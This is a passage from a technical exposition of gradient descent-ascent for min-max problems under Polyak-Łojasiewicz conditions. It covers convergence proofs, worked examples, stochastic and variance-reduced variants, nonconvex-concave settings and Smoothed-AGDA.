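The separate QG constant matters for Kalogiannis and colleagues because they add a regulariser of small weight τ to a game whose payoff is concave only after a change of variables. The regulariser directly gives QG with a constant of order τ, while their derivation of proximal PL gives a constant of order τ². With τ = 0.01 and all other factors set to 1, the bound is of order 10,000 using proximal PL alone and of order 1,000 using both constants. The argument from QG alone also works on a convex set Y and would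 give a bound of order 100.

### The outer function

Φ is a maximum of many functions, and such a maximum can have kinks. For example, the function xy − (y² − 1)² has two best responses to x = 0, y = 1 and y = −1. Near 0, y = 1 is better for positive x and y = −1 is better for negative x, so Φ behaves like |x|. One-sided PL rules out such kinks even when the best response is not unique.

Let y* be a best response to x. Move x by a small vector v, and let y′ be a best response to x + v with ‖y′ − y*‖ ≤ κ_y‖v‖. Expanding f around (x, y*) gives

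Φ(x + v) − Φ(x) = ∇_x f(x, y*)·v + ∇_y f(x, y*)·(y′ − y*) + error.

The middle term is zero because y* is a maximiser. L-smoothness bounds the error by (L/2)(1 + κ_y²)‖v‖², which is negligible compared with ‖v‖ for small v. Therefore Φ is differentiable, and

∇Φ(x) = ∇_x f(x, y*).

This holds for every best response y*, so ∇_x f has the same value at all of them. Danskin's theorem gives the same formula when the best response is unique, and Nouiehed and colleagues extended it to this setting, where there may be several.

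The bound on best responses implies that Φ is smooth. When x moves from x₁ to x₂ and the best response moves from y₁ to y₂, the gradient of Φ changes by at most L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + L‖y₁ − y₂‖. Since ‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ κ_y‖x₁ − x₂‖, this change is at most L(1 + κ_y)‖x₁ − x₂‖, so Φ is smooth with constant L_Φ = L(1 + κ_y) ≤ 2Lκ_y.

Φ can therefore be much more sharply curved than f. The function f(x, y) = xy − 0.005y² has L ≈ 1 and μ_y = 0.01, and its outer function Φ(x) = 50x² has second derivative 100. A step size of 1 would be safe for a function with smoothness constant 1, but gradient descent on Φ diverges for any step size above 0.02.

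So far only the maximising player's condition has been necessary. If f also satisfies PL in x, then Φ satisfies PL with the same constant μ_x. Yang and colleagues prove this in two lines. Apply the condition in x at the point (x, y*), where f equals Φ(x) and ∇_x f equals ∇Φ(x):

½‖∇Φ(x)‖² ≥ μ_x(Φ(x) − min over x′ of f(x′, y*)).

Since f(x′, y*) ≤ Φ(x′) for every x′, the minimum on the right is at most Φ*. Replacing it with Φ* cannot increase the right side, so ½‖∇Φ(x)‖² ≥ μ_x(Φ(x) − Φ*).

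Φ is thus a PL function with condition number L_Φ/μ_x ≤ 2κ_xκ_y. If y were an exact best response to x at every step, gradient descent on Φ would converge linearly. GDA takes only one ascent step in y for each descent step in x, so its convergence proof must account for the error in the estimated gradient of Φ.

### Stationary points and saddle points

In a general min-max problem, different definitions of a solution can give different points. A stationary point is a pair where both partial gradients are zero. A global minimax point is a pair (x*, y*) in which x* minimises Φ and y* is a best response to x*. Yang and colleagues show that under two-sided PL, the stationary points, global minimax points and saddle points are the same.

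- At a stationary point, both gradients in the two PL inequalities are zero, so both gaps are zero. Neither player can gain by changing its own variable, and the point is a saddle point.
- At a saddle point, y* is a best response to x*, so Φ(x*) = f(x*, y*). For every x, f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) ≤ Φ(x), so x* minimises Φ and the point is a global minimax point.
- At a global minimax point, ∇_y f = 0 because y* is a maximiser, and ∇_x f(x*, y*) = ∇Φ(x*) = 0 because x* minimises Φ. The point is stationary.

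Under one-sided PL, a global minimax point need not be a saddle point. The function −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 satisfies one-sided PL with μ_y = 1, and its outer function is 3x²/2. The origin is its only stationary point and its only global minimax point. When y = 0, however, the minimising player's loss is −x²/2, which the player can lower without limit by moving x away from 0. The origin is therefore not a saddle point, and the function has no other.

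Two-sided PL also gives a test for approximate solutions. Adding the two inequalities shows that

Φ(x) − min over x′ of f(x′, y) ≤ ‖∇_x f(x, y)‖²/(2μ_x) + ‖∇_y f(x, y)‖²/(2μ_y).

The left side is the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own variable. If both gradients have norm 0.01 and μ_x = μ_y = 0.1, neither player can gain more than 0.0005.

Yang and colleagues assume that each player's own problem has a solution and also that f has at least one saddle point. Chen and colleagues adopt the same saddle-point assumption. For an L-smooth f on the whole space, however, a saddle point exists whenever the other assumptions hold. For any fixed y, Φ(x) is at least f(x, y), which has a finite minimum over x, so Φ is bounded below. The argument above gives PL for Φ relative to its greatest lower bound. The steps of gradient descent on Φ with step size 1/L_Φ therefore have finite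 total length, and the iterates converge to a point where Φ attains that bound. This point and a best response to it form a global minimax point, and hence a saddle point.

When a saddle point exists, the minimum over x of the maximum over y equals the maximum over y of the minimum over x, so the order of play doesn't matter. This equality fails for (x − y)² with x and y in [−1, 1], where the first quantity is 1 and the second is 0.

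### Properties that can fail

The proof of linear convergence for strongly convex-concave functions relied on strong monotonicity of the joint field V = (∇_x f, −∇_y f), which two-sided PL does not imply. In the example of Yang and colleagues, with y fixed at π/2, ∇_x f falls from about 3.80 at x = 1.4 to about 2.63 at x = 1.7. If V were monotone, ∇_x f could not decrease as x increases.

That example is still easy for GDA because 0 is each player's best response whatever the opponent does. As a result, −V always has a component towards the saddle point at the origin, and small simultaneous steps reduce the distance to it. In general, each player's best response depends on the opponent's variable, and a step towards the current best response can lead away from the saddle point.

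The distance to the solution can grow even when the players don't interact. The function f(x, y) = h(x) − y²/2, where h is the "toilet flush" function of Karimi and colleagues, satisfies two-sided PL, but the distance still grows from some starting points.

Nor does the saddle point have to be unique. In robust least squares with a rank-deficient A, the saddle points fill a whole line or a higher-dimensional flat set, as the minimisers do in ordinary least squares. All saddle points have the same value, and they are interchangeable: if (x*, y*) and (x°, y°) are saddle points, so is (x*, y°). To see this, apply the definition of a saddle point four times:

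f(x*, y°) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x°, y*) ≤ f(x°, y°) ≤ f(x*, y°).

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same number, so all its values are equal. This means y° is a best response to x*, and x* is a best response to y°. The players can therefore choose their strategies from different saddle points without either losing anything.

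## How do the conditions give simultaneous gradient descent-ascent a linear rate?

Two-sided PL makes Φ a PL function, but GDA updates x using ∇_x f at the current y instead of ∇Φ. These updates still decrease Φ if y stays close enough to a best response as x moves, so a convergence proof has to show that y does.

Yang, Kiyavash and He, in *Global Convergence and Variance Reduction for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, the conference version of the paper that introduced the two-sided condition, proved this for alternating GDA. Take the step sizes

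η_y = 1/L and η_x = 1/(18κ_y²L),

and measure the error by

V_t = Φ(x_t) − Φ* + (1/10)(Φ(x_t) − f(x_t, y_t)).

Then, from any starting point,

V_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/(36κ_xκ_y²)) V_t.

About 36κ_xκ_y²·ln(1/ε) steps therefore reduce V to ε times its initial value.

Their analysis relied on the alternating updates and left the simultaneous form open. Chen and colleagues proved that simultaneous GDA also converges linearly. With η_y = 1/L and η_x = 1/(132κ_y²L), each step multiplies a similar error, with weight 1/22 in place of 1/10, by at most 1 − 1/(264κ_xκ_y²). The number of steps is again of order κ_xκ_y²·log(1/ε), with a larger constant.

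The proof below uses the same estimates as theirs but applies PL in y at a different point. It therefore covers both forms of GDA at once and gives simultaneous GDA the smaller constant, 36, as well.

### Two gaps in one function

The outer gap is A_t = Φ(x_t) − Φ*. The tracking gap, B_t = Φ(x_t) − f(x_t, y_t), is the amount that the maximising player could still gain by changing y. Neither gap can be negative, and both are zero exactly when (x_t, y_t) is a saddle point. The error is V_t = A_t + B_t/10. V is called a Lyapunov function because it shrinks at every step, even though A_t or B_t may not.

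A small example shows why the proof needs both gaps. Let x = (x₁, x₂), let y be a single number, and write u = x₁ + x₂. The function is

f(x, y) = ½u² + 4uy − y².

The function f(x, y) = ½u² + 4uy − y², with u = x₁ + x₂, doesn't change when x moves along the direction (1, −1), so it is not strongly convex in x. Both components of ∇_x f equal u + 4y, so half the squared gradient norm is (u + 4y)². The minimising player's gap is half of that, which gives μ_x = 2. In y, half the squared gradient is 2(y − 2u)² and the gap is (y − 2u)², so μ_y = 2. The eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives are 6, 0 and −6, so L = 6 and κ_x = κ_y = 3. The best response is y = 2u, the outer function is 4.5u², and the saddle points form the line u = 0, y = 0.

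The step sizes above are η_y = 1/6 and η_x = 1/972. One step of simultaneous GDA from two different starting points gives:

| Start | Outer gap A | Tracking gap B | V = A + B/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, y = −1 | 4.50 → 4.56 | 9 → 4.05 | 5.40 → 4.96 |
| u = 1, y = 2 | 4.50 → 4.33 | 0 → 0.0014 | 4.50 → 4.34 |

V falls from both starts. From the first, y is so far from the best response that ∇_x f has the wrong sign, so the minimising player moves away from the solution and A rises. From the second, y is already a best response, but x moves, so y is no longer quite a best response and B rises.

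### The proof, step by step

Let G_t = ‖∇Φ(x_t)‖² be the squared gradient norm of the outer function, and let E_t = ‖∇_x f(x_t, y_t) − ∇Φ(x_t)‖² be the squared error in the gradient that updates x.

Start with the descent on Φ. The outer function is smooth with constant at most 2κ_yL, and η_x is well below 1/(2κ_yL), so

Φ(x_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(x_t) − η_x ∇Φ(x_t)·∇_x f(x_t, y_t) + (η_x/2)‖∇_x f(x_t, y_t)‖².

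Completing the square turns this into

A_{t+1} ≤ A_t − (η_x/2)G_t + (η_x/2)E_t.

If the gradient were exact, E_t would be zero and this would be ordinary gradient descent. x still makes progress as long as the error is smaller than the true gradient.

Quadratic growth in y controls the error. The earlier QG bound on the error in the minimising player's gradient, with μ_Q = μ_y, gives

E_t ≤ (2L²/μ_y)B_t = 2κ_yL·B_t.

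Next comes the ascent in y, which shrinks the tracking gap. Let B′_t = Φ(x_{t+1}) − f(x_{t+1}, y_t) be the gap after x has moved but before y has. In alternating GDA, the y-step is a plain gradient step on −f(x_{t+1}, ·), a PL function with condition number κ_y, so it multiplies B′_t by at most 1 − 1/κ_y. In simultaneous GDA the y-step uses a stale gradient, computed at x_t. L-smoothness and η_y = 1/L give

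f(x_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) ≥ f(x_{t+1}, y_t) + (1/2L)‖∇_y f(x_{t+1}, y_t)‖² − (1/2L)‖∇_y f(x_{t+1}, y_t) − ∇_y f(x_t, y_t)‖².

PL in y, applied at the point (x_{t+1}, y_t), bounds the middle term from below by B′_t/κ_y. The two gradients in the last term differ by at most L times the length of the x-step, which is η_x‖∇_x f(x_t, y_t)‖. Therefore

B_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/κ_y)B′_t + (Lη_x²/2)‖∇_x f(x_t, y_t)‖².

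In this proof, the two forms of GDA differ only in the last term, which is small because it contains η_x².

The x-step also causes drift, because it changes the gap that y has to close:

B′_t − B_t = [Φ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t)] + [f(x_t, y_t) − f(x_{t+1}, y_t)].

The descent inequality bounds the first bracket. The second bracket is the amount by which the minimising player lowers f, and L-smoothness limits it to (η_x + Lη_x²/2)‖∇_x f(x_t, y_t)‖². Now use ‖∇_x f(x_t, y_t)‖² ≤ 2G_t + 2E_t and Lη_x ≤ 1/18, and collect the terms:

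B_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/κ_y)B_t + 1.7η_xG_t + 2.7η_xE_t.

Adding a tenth of this to the descent inequality gives

V_{t+1} ≤ A_t + (1 − 1/κ_y)B_t/10 − 0.33η_xG_t + 0.77η_xE_t.

PL in x makes Φ a PL function with constant μ_x, so G_t ≥ 2μ_xA_t. The term −0.33η_xG_t therefore removes at least the fraction μ_xη_x/2 = 1/(36κ_xκ_y²) of A_t.

For the tracking gap, the error bound and the choice of η_x give η_xE_t ≤ B_t/(9κ_y), so the error term adds at most 0.086B_t/κ_y, while the ascent removes 0.1B_t/κ_y. The net effect is to shrink B_t/10 by a fraction of at least 1/(7κ_y), which is more than 1/(36κ_xκ_y²). Both parts of V therefore shrink by a fraction of at least 1/(36κ_xκ_y²), which proves the theorem.

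### Where the factors come from

The factor κ_y² has two sources. Under QG, a tracking gap B produces a gradient error of order κ_yL·B, and each ascent step closes only a fraction 1/κ_y of the gap. For the ascent to outweigh the error, η_xκ_yL must be at most of order 1/κ_y, so η_x must be at most of order 1/(κ_y²L). With η_x of that order, the outer gap shrinks at each step by a fraction of order μ_xη_x, which is 1/(κ_xκ_y²).

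The weight 1/10 is a compromise. With a weight above about 0.29, the drift term 1.7η_xG_t could cancel the descent on Φ. With a much smaller weight, the ascent would contribute too little, and η_x would have to shrink in proportion to the weight.

Chen and colleagues instead apply PL in y at the old pair (x_t, y_t). They must then convert one gradient into the other, which halves the gain from the ascent. They also bound the stale-gradient term by η_x‖∇_x f‖², although it is far smaller. These two steps account for most of the difference between 36 and 264. The difference comes from the proof and gives no reason to expect simultaneous GDA to be slower under the two-sided condition.

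Keeping the QG constant separate improves the result. The error bound is then E_t ≤ (2L²/μ_Q)B_t, and the same proof works with the larger step size η_x = μ_yμ_Q/(18L³). The contraction factor becomes

1 − μ_xμ_yμ_Q/(36L³),

so one of the two factors of L/μ_y turns into L/μ_Q. If the maximising player's gap has the shape z² + 3 sin²z, its QG constant is more than eleven times its PL constant, and the bound on the number of steps falls by that factor.

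The proof uses PL in x only to show that Φ satisfies PL, and it applies the condition only where y is a best response. If Φ satisfies PL with a constant larger than μ_x, that constant can replace μ_x in the rate. In the example, Φ has PL constant 18, whereas μ_x is 2.

### The same argument in continuous time

Doan (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics…*, studied the flow

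dx/dt = −α∇_x f, dy/dt = β∇_y f,

in which α and β set the players' speeds. Because a flow takes no discrete steps, the proof needs only two inequalities:

dA/dt ≤ −(α/2)G + (α/2)E,
dB/dt ≤ −β‖∇_y f‖² + (3α/2)G + (5α/2)E.

With β = 10κ_y²α and V = A + B/10 as before, the PL and QG bounds give dV/dt ≤ −(μ_xα/2)V. The argument has the same structure as in discrete time, with the same weight and a speed ratio of order κ_y². This does not contradict Mourrat's cycling flow, because that flow moves both players at the same speed.

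Doan also shows that the ratio depends on the coupling between the players. The paper replaces L with L_xy, which bounds how fast each player's gradient changes with the opponent's variable. L_xy is enough to bound the error E because E comes entirely from y not being the best response to x.

Doan sets α and β so that V decays at least as fast as exp(−t/(20κ²)), where κ = L_xy/μ and μ is the smaller PL constant. The paper presents the κ² dependence as an improvement on κ³ and as an answer to Yang and colleagues' conjecture that no analysis of alternating GDA can improve the κ³.

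The apparent gain comes from how Doan scales time. When μ_x = μ_y = μ and L_xy = L, Doan's β equals 1/μ, which is κ times the largest step size, 1/L, that the discrete proof allows for y. One discrete step therefore covers only 1/κ of a unit of Doan's time, and the decay per step is 1/(20κ³). The flow result confirms the discrete bound up to a constant, but it is not evidence for or against the conjecture.

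### From function values to distance

V measures gaps in value, but it also bounds the distance to the set of saddle points. Let x̂ be the minimiser of Φ nearest to x. Φ is a PL function, so it satisfies QG, and ‖x − x̂‖² ≤ 2A/μ_x. Let y′ be the best response to x nearest to y, so that ‖y − y′‖² ≤ 2B/μ_y by QG in y. Best responses move at most κ_y times as far as x, so x̂ has a best response ŷ with ‖y′ − ŷ‖ ≤ κ_y‖x − x̂‖. The pair (x̂, ŷ) is a global minimax point and hence a saddle point. Adding up the pieces gives

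‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² ≤ max{(2 + 4κ_y²)/μ_x, 40/μ_y}·V.

The squared distance to the saddle set is therefore at most a fixed multiple of V, so it converges to zero at the same linear rate.

The iterates also converge to a single saddle point. This needs a separate argument because the nearest saddle point might change from step to step. The length of each step is at most a constant times √V_t. For example, L-smoothness gives ‖∇_y f(x_t, y_t)‖² ≤ 2LB_t, so the y-step has length at most √(2B_t/L). The step lengths therefore shrink geometrically and have a finite sum, which implies convergence. Chen and colleagues use this argument to bound the distance to the limit. Their bound multiplies the geometric factor by a large power of the condition numbers, but this power affects the number of steps only through the logarithm, so the number of steps is of order κ_xκ_y²·log(κ_xκ_y/ε).

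### The example in numbers

For f = ½u² + 4uy − y², the product κ_xκ_y² is 27, and each step multiplies V by at most 1 − 1/972. The theorem therefore guarantees that V shrinks by a factor of 1,000 after about 6,700 steps.

Starting from x = (1, 0), y = 0, where V = 4.9, simultaneous GDA needs only 176 steps to bring V below 0.0049. The distance bound then guarantees that the iterate is within 0.31 of the saddle line. Its actual distance is 0.07, down from 0.71 at the start. Since both components of ∇_x f are equal, x₁ − x₂ never changes, and the iterates converge to x = (½, −½), y = 0.

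Much of the slack comes from μ_x. Replacing it with 18, the PL constant of Φ, brings the guarantee down to about 740 steps. The rest comes mostly from η_x, which is more cautious than this function requires:

| η_x (with η_y = 1/6) | Steps for a thousandfold reduction of V |
|---|---|
| 1/7128, the value of Chen and colleagues | about 1,350 (guaranteed: 49,200) |
| 1/972 | 176 (guaranteed: 6,700) |
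| 1/200 | 28 |
| 1/6, equal to η_y | never: the iterates spiral outwards |

η_x can be too large, but on this function it can safely go far above the theorem's value. The safe range is narrower for some other functions. Ha (2026) proves in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* that, with PL in y alone, GDA can fail to find a stationary point of Φ when η_y/η_x is of smaller order than κ_y².

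### Noisy gradients

In machine learning, f is usually an average over many data points, and each step estimates the gradient from a random sample. Yang and colleagues analyse alternating GDA with gradient estimates that are correct on average and have variance at most σ². With constant step sizes,

V_t ≤ (1 − μ_xη_x/2)^t V_0 + δ,

where the expected error stops improving at a noise floor δ. If η_x = η_y/(18κ_y²), their formula for δ comes to about 1.8κ_xκ_y²η_yσ². Each noisy y-step adds an error of order Lη_y²σ² to the tracking gap, while the contraction removes only a fraction μ_xη_x/2 of V. The floor is the level at which the two balance.

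In the example, σ = 0.1 gives a floor of about 0.08. A thousandfold reduction requires V below 0.0049, so η_y would have to fall from 1/6 to less than 1/100, which would slow convergence towards the floor in the same proportion.

If the step sizes decay like 1/t, with their ratio fixed at 18κ_y², the error floor disappears, but the error falls only like 1/t instead of linearly. Its leading term is of order κ⁵σ²/(μt), where κ = L/μ and μ is again the smaller PL constant. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with constant steps, so that the initial error no longer matters when the decay begins. In their experiments on robust least squares, the noisy method with constant steps made fast progress at first and then stalled, as the theorem predicts.

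Variance reduction recovers the linear rate when f is an average of finitely many functions, f = (1/n)Σf_i. The idea is to make the noise vanish as the iterates converge. Write z for the pair (x, y). Every so often, the algorithm stores a snapshot z̃ of the current pair and computes the full gradient there. In between, it picks a random i and uses the estimate

∇f_i(z) − ∇f_i(z̃) + ∇f(z̃).

This estimate equals ∇f(z) on average. If each f_i is L-smooth, its variance is at most L²‖z − z̃‖², which goes to zero as z and z̃ approach the same saddle point, so the step sizes can stay constant. Only the average f has to satisfy two-sided PL.

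Yang and colleagues combined this estimate, known as SVRG, with alternating GDA. Chen and colleagues proved a matching result for the simultaneous form, with κ_xκ_y² in place of κ³. They then replaced the snapshot with a running estimate, which the algorithm corrects at each step by the change in the gradient since the previous step. This method, SPIDER-GDA, uses random batches of √n functions and recomputes the full gradient every √n steps.

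The natural measure of cost is the number of gradients of single functions f_i. The table leaves out constants and the factor log(1/ε):

| Method | Cost | With n = 10,000 and κ_x = κ_y = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GDA with full gradients | nκ_xκ_y² | 10,000,000 |
| GDA with SVRG | n + n^(2/3)κ_xκ_y² | 470,000 |
| SPIDER-GDA | n + √n·κ_xκ_y² | 110,000 |

The constants are large, however. With η_x = 1/(3840κ_y²L), the theorem for SPIDER-GDA guarantees that the expected error halves in about 7,680κ_xκ_y² steps, whereas full-gradient GDA needs at most 25κ_xκ_y². A SPIDER-GDA step computes fewer component gradients than a GDA step, but only by a factor of order √n, so its guarantee is better than GDA's only once n reaches around a million.

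In practice people tune the step sizes, and experiments are a better guide than these constants. Yang and colleagues' variance-reduced method clearly beat full-gradient GDA on robust least squares when the condition number was large, and on an imitation-learning problem in which a controller learns to copy an expert. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SPIDER-GDA needed fewer gradients than the SVRG method, but the test function was the rank-deficient quadratic that fails the two-sided PL condition, so those runs don't test the theorem.

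## What can be proved when only the maximising side satisfies the condition?

Without PL in x, most of the proof of the linear rate still holds, but ∇Φ can be small where Φ is far from its minimum. The literature divides such problems into three classes. In all of them f is L-smooth and may depend on x in any way:

- In a nonconvex-strongly-concave problem, f is μ_y-strongly concave in y for every x.
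- In a nonconvex-PL problem, f satisfies one-sided PL with constant μ_y.
- In a nonconvex-concave problem, f is only concave in y, and y ranges over a bounded convex set Y.

The first class is the easiest. Neither of the other two contains the other, because a PL function of y need not be concave, and a linear function of y is concave but can violate PL. Below, κ means κ_y = L/μ_y, the only remaining condition number.

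### A weaker target

Minimising Φ under one-sided PL is intractable in general, because it is as hard as minimising an arbitrary smooth function g. The function f(x, y) = g(x) − y²/2 satisfies one-sided PL, and its outer function is g. The usual target is instead an ε-stationary point of Φ, a point x with ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε. Since Φ is smooth with constant at most 2κL, moving x a distance r from such a point lowers the worst-case loss by at most εr + κLr².

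An ε-stationary point may lie near a local minimum of Φ, or even a local maximum. A minimiser of Φ also need not belong to a saddle point. For example, the function −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 from earlier has no saddle point.

Some theorems instead bound the two partial gradients of f. Under one-sided PL, ∇_x f and ∇Φ differ by at most κ‖∇_y f‖, so ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ 2ε whenever ‖∇_x f‖ ≤ ε and ‖∇_y f‖ ≤ ε/κ. If the bound on ‖∇_y f‖ is only ε, then ‖∇Φ‖ can be of order κε.

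### GDA as inexact gradient descent on Φ

Suppose first that the minimising player knows an exact best response at every step. Gradient descent on Φ with step size 1/L_Φ then lowers Φ by at least ‖∇Φ‖²/(2L_Φ) per step. Φ can fall by at most Δ = Φ(x_0) − Φ* in total, so the method reaches an ε-stationary point within 2L_ΦΔ/ε² steps, which is at most 4κLΔ/ε². The order 1/ε² is optimal for gradient methods, even when f does not depend on y.

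Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and Lee (2018), in *Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, replace the exact best response with K ascent steps of size 1/L, followed by one descent step of size 1/L_Φ. The K ascent steps multiply the tracking gap by at most (1 − 1/κ)^K, and the squared error in the gradient of Φ is at most 2κL times the gap that remains. If the gap at the start of each inner loop is at most B, then K of order κ·ln(κLB/ε²) brings the error below ε/4. Summing the descent inequality over T outer steps gives

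average of ‖∇Φ(x_t)‖² ≤ ε²/16 + 2L_ΦΔ/T.

With T = 18L_ΦΔ/ε², the right side is 25ε²/144, so at least one iterate has ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ 5ε/12. The total number of ascent steps is of order κ²LΔ/ε² times a logarithmic factor.

The proof has the same error in the QG constant as the paper by Nouiehed and colleagues, but correcting it adds at most κ·ln 2 ascent steps to each inner loop. Their paper extends the method to x in a bounded convex set by projecting each descent step.

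The inner loop is inconvenient because K depends on κ and ε. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, analyse simultaneous GDA with a single ascent step per descent step, for functions that are strongly concave in y. They set η_y = 1/L and η_x = 1/(16(κ+1)²L), and they track the squared distance δ_t from y_t to the unique best response. It satisfies

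δ_t ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 4κ³L²η_x²)δ_{t−1} + 4κ³η_x²‖∇Φ(x_{t−1})‖².

The last term is the disturbance that the x-step causes. The best response moves up to κ times as far as x, which gives κ² after squaring. Separating this movement from the old error costs another factor of order κ. Each disturbance takes about 2κ steps to fade, so the sum of all δ_t contains a term of order κ⁴η_x²Σ‖∇Φ‖². The squared gradient error is at most L²δ_t, so x makes progress when κ⁴L²η_x² is well below 1, that is, when η_x is well below 1/(κ²L). With D the diameter of Y, the method needs a number of steps of order

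(κ²LΔ + κL²D²)/ε².

Under PL the best response may not be unique, and the tracking gap B_t is a better measure than the distance. The proof of the linear rate already contains the necessary inequality. Before it uses PL in x, it shows that V_t = A_t + B_t/10 satisfies

V_{t+1} ≤ V_t − 0.33η_x‖∇Φ(x_t)‖²

with η_x = 1/(18κ²L). Adding this up over T steps bounds the average of ‖∇Φ(x_t)‖² by about 55κ²LV_0/T, for simultaneous and alternating GDA alike. For L = 1, κ = 10, Δ = 1, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this guarantees an ε-stationary point within about 60 million steps, whereas the multi-step bound is about 280 million ascent steps. Both guarantees concern some iterate along the way, which need not be the last one.

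Doan states a similar theorem for the flow, but measures progress by f minus its lowest value over x and y. If f satisfies PL in y and depends on y, that lowest value is −∞, because moving y along −∇_y f makes the tracking gap grow exponentially. The bound is therefore infinite. Measuring progress by A instead repairs the proof, since the two flow inequalities from the previous section then give dV/dt ≤ −0.35α‖∇Φ‖² when β = 10κ²α.

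### When the inner problem is only concave

With y restricted to [−1, 1], the function f(x, y) = xy satisfies neither QG nor proximal PL in y with a positive constant that works for every x. For x > 0 the best response is y = 1, and the maximising player's gap is x(1 − y). QG requires this gap to be at least (μ_Q/2)(1 − y)², which at y = −1 gives μ_Q ≤ x. The proximal PL constant is x/4 for small x, so it also shrinks to zero with x. Without the restriction on y, the maximum over y is infinite for every x ≠ 0.

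The best response jumps from −1 to 1 as x crosses 0, and the outer function is Φ(x) = |x|, which has a kink at its minimum. The slope of Φ is 1 or −1 everywhere else, so a test based on ‖∇Φ‖ rejects both x = 10⁻⁹ and x = 1, since ‖∇Φ‖ = 1 at both points.

Lin and colleagues use the Moreau envelope instead. Although Φ can have kinks, it is L-weakly convex, which means that Φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex. This holds because f(x, y) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex in x for each y, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The envelope is

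Φ_env(x) = min over w of [Φ(w) + L‖w − x‖²].

The bracket is strongly convex in w, so it has a unique minimiser x̂. The envelope is differentiable, with gradient 2L(x − x̂). If this gradient has norm at most ε, then x lies within ε/(2L) of x̂, and Φ has a subgradient of norm at most ε at x̂. At a kink, the subgradients include all the slopes between those on either side. For Φ = |x| and L = 1, the envelope is x² when |x| ≤ ½ and |x| − ¼ otherwise, so near 0 its gradient has norm at most ε exactly when |x| ≤ ε/2.

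To bound the envelope's gradient, Lin and colleagues assume that ‖∇_x f‖ ≤ M and follow the tracking gap over blocks of N steps. If x stood still, N ascent steps would reduce the gap to about LD²/(2N). But x moves by up to Mη_x per step, which can raise the gap by an amount of order M²η_x per step, or M²η_xN over a block. The best N balances the two effects and gives an average gap of order MD√(Lη_x). The descent inequality for the envelope then yields

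average of ‖∇Φ_env(x_t)‖² ≤ 4Δ/(η_xT) + 8L·(average gap) + 4η_xLM².

The middle term falls below ε² only if η_x is of order ε⁴/(L³M²D²). The first term then requires a number of steps of order L³M²D²Δ/ε⁶. This rate first appeared in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019). With all constants equal to 1, it gives about 10⁶ steps for ε = 0.1 and 10¹² for ε = 0.01. More complicated methods with nested loops need only order 1/ε³ steps, up to logarithms.

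This theorem is consistent with the failure of GDA on xy because it bounds only x. With y in [−1, 1], η_y = 1 and η_x = 10⁻⁴, x eventually swings between about −0.01 and 0.01, while y keeps swinging between −1 and 1. In adversarial training, the analogous outcome would be a nearly optimal robust classifier with an adversary's variable that never settles.

### Subtracting a small quadratic

Another remedy is to change the function. Nouiehed and colleagues replace f with

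f_λ(x, y) = f(x, y) − (λ/2)‖y − ȳ‖²

for a fixed point ȳ in Y and a small λ > 0. This function is λ-strongly concave in y, which restores QG, proximal PL and the smoothness of the outer function, with a condition number of about L/λ.

The regularisation introduces a bias. For f = xy on [−1, 1] with ȳ = 1, the new outer function is x + x²/(2λ) for x between −2λ and 0, so its minimiser is −λ instead of 0. In general, regularisation lowers the outer function by at most λD²/2 at any point. A smaller λ reduces the bias but worsens the conditioning.

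Nouiehed and colleagues choose λ = ε/(4R), where R is the radius of a ball that contains Y. The quadratic then changes ∇_y f by at most ε/2, which is half the permitted error. With this λ, L_Φ is of order 1/ε, so the method needs order 1/ε³ descent steps. Before each one, it runs order ε^(−1/2)·log(1/ε) steps of accelerated ascent, a faster variant of gradient ascent. The total is of order ε^(−3.5) steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

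This count is for approximate stationarity of f, which is a weaker guarantee than a small gradient of the envelope. Making the envelope's gradient small requires a much smaller λ, because a change of λD²/2 in Φ can change that gradient by up to 2D√(λL). Keeping this change below ε requires λ of order ε²/(LD²). The condition number κ is then of order 1/ε², so the κ²/ε² steps of ordinary GDA again become 1/ε⁶.

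In practice the quadratic can help. Nouiehed and colleagues trained an image classifier to minimise its largest loss over three categories of clothing. Here y contains the weights on the three losses, so f is linear in y. Over 50 runs with the Adam optimiser, accuracy on the worst category averaged 68% after ordinary training, 71% after min-max training without the quadratic, and 73% with it (λ = 0.1).

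### Smoothed-AGDA

A quadratic in x can improve the dependence on κ without a bias, provided that its centre moves with the iterates. *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (2020) introduced the idea for functions that are concave in y. Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, proved that the resulting method, Smoothed-AGDA, reduces κ² to κ under one-sided PL. The method keeps a third variable z, the anchor, and repeats three updates:

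1. x_{t+1} = x_t − η_x[∇_x f(x_t, y_t) + 2L(x_t − z_t)]
2. y_{t+1} = y_t + η_y ∇_y f(x_{t+1}, y_t)
3. z_{t+1} = z_t + β(x_{t+1} − z_t)

The first two updates are alternating GDA on the auxiliary function f(x, y) + L‖x − z_t‖². The extra term pulls x towards the anchor z_t, and the third update moves the anchor a small fraction β of the way towards x. With β = 1 the anchor coincides with x, the pull disappears, and the method is ordinary alternating GDA.

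For a fixed anchor z, the auxiliary function is L-strongly convex in x, because f curves downwards by at most L and the added term contributes 2L. The minimising player's condition number is therefore at most 3, whatever κ is. If x̂ is the x-part of the auxiliary solution, then 2L(z − x̂) is the gradient of the Moreau envelope at z, so moving z towards x is approximate gradient descent on the envelope, with step size β/(2L). The envelope has the same stationary points as Φ, so the added quadratic term causes no bias. The envelope's smoothness constant is at most 2L, whereas that of Φ can be of order κL.

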